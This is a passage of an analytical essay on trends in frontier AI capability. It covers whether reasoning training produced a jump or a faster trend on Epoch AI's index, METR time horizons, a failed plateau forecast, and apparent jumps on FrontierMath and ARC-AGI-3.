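The slopes differ mainly because of GPT-4, which was so far ahead of its time that it held the record for about a year, longer than any model since. A trend that starts with GPT-4 is too shallow, so later models seem to arrive earlier than expected. A trend that starts in 2021 includes the large gains that led up to GPT-4.

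The middle row has a different weakness, which is that its line includes models as late as GPT-4.5, from February 2025, while AI Impacts would use only models from before the jump. But the later models show what developers were achieving at the same time without the new method. Both of the lower rows put the jump at about a year ahead of trend, which seems the best estimate. That is a clear discontinuity for a field that moves this fast, but well short of the three or four years that would make it a large one. The jump came in two parts, with the September release only seven or eight months ahead of Epoch AI's line and o1 adding the rest three months later.

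### Reasoning training

The best recent candidate for a basic mechanism is reasoning training, the new method in o1. People had known for some years that a language model often answers better if it first writes out intermediate steps. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to do this well. The model writes many long solutions to a problem with a checkable answer, and training makes it more likely to write solutions like those that reached the correct answer.

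Nobody has to write example solutions, and over many rounds the model can pick up habits such as checking a result or abandoning an approach that isn't working. It can also make good use of extra compute when it answers, because it can work longer on a hard problem. Bengio and colleagues report particularly large gains from this in mathematics, software engineering and science.

Later systems build on reasoning training, as they must if it is a basic mechanism. Epoch AI simply counts every new model from March 2025 on as a reasoning model. But like the first opsin, reasoning training mostly combined existing parts: language models, reinforcement learning and written-out steps. It also works only if the model can already earn some rewards when training starts.

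OpenAI did not keep the advantage for long. DeepSeek and Google released reasoning models in January 2025, and Anthropic followed in February. DeepSeek's R1 scored 139.7, already above o1-preview's 135.8. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the record from o1 at the end of March. The lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, and a model typically holds it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

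### A faster trend

The lasting effect of the change in 2024 was faster progress. Epoch AI's trend line for record-setting reasoning models rises by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models. The two lines were 4.7 points apart when o1-preview appeared. If the line for other models had continued to June 2026, the gap would have grown to about 18 points. Roughly a quarter of that gap comes from the initial jump and the rest from the steeper slope.

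The BIC comparison used earlier on the invented series supports this when applied to the 18 record scores from GPT-4 to Fable 5. With a possible break between June and September 2024, the BIC is 45.8 for a single straight line, 47.5 for a jump with no change of slope, and 15.7 for a jump and a new slope. Lower is better, so the last description fits best by a wide margin. The size of the change in slope is much less certain, since the current pace is 4.7 times the slope in the top row of the previous table and 1.7 times the slope in the bottom row.

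The result also appears in measures other than the index. Epoch AI examined four measures in its April 2026 report. The index, METR's time horizons and a combined mathematics score each showed a jump and a trend two to three times as fast for reasoning models. Several smoothly accelerating curves also fitted well, so Epoch AI could not determine the shape of the speed-up. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not aimed at such conditions. But the WeirdML record covers only about a year before reasoning models, so a break in the trend could easily go undetected.

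It is harder to show that reasoning training caused the faster trend. Epoch AI's older analysis dates the index's acceleration to April 2024, five months before o1-preview. The method could explain the early date. If the analysis fits two straight lines that must meet, with no jump between them, the steeper line has to start early to reach the later scores. Epoch AI's line for reasoning models, extended backwards, meets the other line in February 2024, so a method that rules out jumps could date the break to the spring even if nothing had changed until September.

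There is also some evidence that progress sped up before o1. From Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to GPT-4.5 a year later, the best score of any model without reasoning rose by 11 points. That is much closer to the reasoning models' 14 points a year than to the 6 points a year for the whole period, though GPT-4's long lead lowers the latter figure. Part of the 11-point rise probably came from rivals catching up with GPT-4 and passing it. But Epoch AI also points out that over the same few months developers were making heavier use of reinforcement learning and of compute when running models, and some of that work may have improved models that do not write out long solutions. Reasoning training probably explains most of the jump, and a smaller and less certain share of the faster pace.

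Progress has not slowed since. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, scored 167, according to Epoch AI's page on the model. The trend for reasoning models predicted 165.3. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The trend predicted about 168, so the score came roughly five months early, at the top of the 90% interval for a new record. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matches it, according to Zvi's weekly AI news review, *AI #195*, which makes a fluke in the testing of one model less likely. If no other model took the record in between, the step from GPT-6 Astra to Fable 5.2 was about 7 points in ten weeks, as large as either o1 step. One score at the edge of the interval is not yet a break in the trend, and nobody has connected the step to a new mechanism as clear as reasoning training.

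These results still can't distinguish a trend break from a long burst. Under the example predictions in the section on testing, a burst could last two years before the pace fell back. The two years after o1-preview's release ended only in September 2026, so the period that would decide the question has just begun.

### METR's time horizons

Index points have no everyday meaning, whereas METR's measure is in minutes and hours of skilled people's work. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. Most of the tasks are in software. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* gives METR's formula for the chance of success, which amounts to

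chance = 1 / (1 + (task length / horizon)^β)

where β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A task exactly as long as the horizon gives a chance of 50%.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

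All but the last of these values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). METR later corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

In the January table, the horizon doubled about every six and a half months over the whole period since 2019, but every 89 days from 2024 on. Later estimates are less extreme. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. Epoch AI also finds a speedup, but dates it to October 2024 and estimates it at only 40%, which would shorten a doubling time of seven months to five. All of these estimates show that progress sped up, but the size of the speedup depends on the starting date and the method.

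A model's 50% horizon is also longer than the tasks it can complete reliably. In February 2026, when the best models had horizons of several hours, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. A year earlier, the figure had been under 10 minutes. Someone who needs reliable work would therefore have seen the same kind of growth, but from a much lower level.

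METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. If β is 1 in the formula, a model with a 16-hour horizon completes 67% of eight-hour tasks and 94% of one-hour tasks, while a model with twice that horizon completes 80% and 97%. The collection has only a few very long tasks, so a handful of lucky or unlucky attempts could hide this difference or double it. The measure is now least precise for the most capable models, where a jump or a plateau would be most interesting.

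### A forecast of a plateau

The S-shaped curves in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, which appeared in February 2026, rest on the idea that the horizon is the product of two technologies:

horizon = base ability × (1 + g × reasoning)

One technology takes over as another levels off. If one method raises the horizon tenfold over two years and then stops helping, and a second does the same over the next two years, a graph of the horizon looks like steady exponential growth. Someone who extends that graph is assuming, perhaps without noticing, that a third method will take over when the second stops helping.

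The fitted curve for base ability passes its turning point in November 2024, and the curve for reasoning does so in June 2026. Such a curve is at half its final height at the turning point, so gains in reasoning after June 2026 could at most double the horizon before the predicted plateau.

The paper also fits a single S-shaped curve directly to the horizons, with a turning point in June 2025. This simpler curve had by far the smallest error on the existing data, but its forecast failed almost at once. GPT-5 came out two months after the turning point, when the curve was already past half its final height, so the ceiling could not be much more than twice GPT-5's horizon, or about seven hours. Claude Mythos Preview reached a horizon of at least 16 hours in March 2026, a month after the paper appeared.

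The forecast from the two-part model is harder to check, because METR's tasks can't measure the horizons in question. The Epoch index is a rough substitute. It has lately risen by 14 points a year while the horizon doubled about every four months, so one doubling has gone with a rise of a little under 5 points. From Fable 5 in June to Fable 5.2 in November, the record score rose by more than 11 points. That would normally mean more than two doublings, but only one from reasoning was still possible under the model. The conversion is crude, and ability in other areas could have risen while the horizon stood still. However, the results up to November 2026 show no sign of a plateau.

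A defender of the model could answer that a new breakthrough must have arrived. The paper explicitly allows for this, but unless there is some independent way to recognise a breakthrough, no result could count against the forecast. The other half of the model, a plateau in base ability, is easier to test, because developers can measure how well a language model predicts text before any reasoning training. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI has published how this measure improved over time in its own models. That record would support the model if the improvement levelled off around the end of 2024, and count against it otherwise. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that more compute for initial training was still making language models better, which is some evidence against a plateau.

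### Two tests that seemed to jump

Scores on single tests have moved far more abruptly than the index. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored under 10% on the fourth and hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. Claude Fable 5 reached 88% on that tier in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The two models' index scores differed by 11.4 points, less than a year's normal progress.

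An S-shaped relation between ability and score can account for this. If Opus 4.5 scored exactly 10%, a curve through its result and Fable 5's has its midpoint at an index value of about 155.6 and predicts 75% for GPT-5.5, which lies between them at 158.6. GPT-5.5 did score about 75%. The check is partly circular if FrontierMath results feed into the index, but it shows that scores could rise from 10% to 88% without a jump in ability, because frontier models were passing through the range where the test is most sensitive.

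ARC-AGI-3 moved even faster. It puts an AI system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions and, as *Claude Debuts Another Opus* puts it, tests how efficiently the system learns them. People can solve all of the environments. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published these best scores in 2026:

| Date | Model | Score | Position on an S-shaped curve |
|---|---|---|---|
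| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | −5.3 |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | −0.8 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 0.5 |

The March score is from the paper's April revision. The original version had 0.37%, for a Google model. The last column is ln(score / (1 − score)), which rises at a steady rate if ability does and scores follow the usual logistic curve.

On the scale in the last column, the pace was almost constant, at about 1.1 a month from March to July and 1.0 a month from July to September. A graph of the scores themselves would look like a sudden breakthrough after a flat start. Three points can't establish a trend, and nobody has shown that scores on this test follow the usual curve, but these points give no reason to look for a special event in either period.

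Epoch AI's table lists more than 30 models from the four months between the March and July scores, so sparse releases don't convincingly explain the rise. The published results may still have a gap, since a model released between these three could already have reached 10% or 20%. A better explanation is that the test was new and developers may not have worked on the skill before, as with AlphaZero's ability to play several games. The index partly supports this. Opus 5 is 6.6 points above Opus 4.6, and Astra is about 5.4 above Opus 5, yet the gain on the S-shaped scale was more than three times as large in the first step as in the second. Ability at this kind of task seems to have grown faster than general ability at first, as it would if developers had begun to work on it.

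The software around the model also affects scores a great deal. Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard set-up, which treats all models alike. On the same day, it scored 99.9% when the foundation tested it with OpenAI's own method of managing what the model keeps in view. Anyone who compared the 30% from July with the 99.9% from September would mistake a change of software for a jump in the model. The difference is still real for users, because they can use the better software too. It could also be an example of a small missing part, if the model already had nearly all of the ability and lacked only a good way to keep track of its discoveries.

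### One number and many tests

The index has the opposite fault from single tests, because it can hide a jump in one ability. Suppose it gave equal weight to 38 benchmarks, the number Ho and colleagues used, and ability on one of them rose by 10 points while the rest did not change. The index would rise by about a quarter of a point, which is normally one week's progress. The graph would therefore look the same as in any other week, even if the ability were hacking into computers or designing a virus, where such a jump would matter a great deal.

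An average also hides lasting unevenness across abilities. Bengio and colleagues note that leading systems excel at expert-level questions but still have trouble counting the objects in a picture or recovering from simple errors in a long task. Such a system can have the same overall ability value as one that is moderately good at everything. The two could have very different effects, especially on work where every part of a task must go right.

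Someone who wants advance warning of a particular ability therefore needs a test of that ability, preferably one on which current models can already solve a few tasks. The 0.50% score on ARC-AGI-3 was too close to zero to give much idea of how far away 30% was. On FrontierMath, a forecaster could have estimated the rest of the curve fairly well from two or three scores in its lower part.
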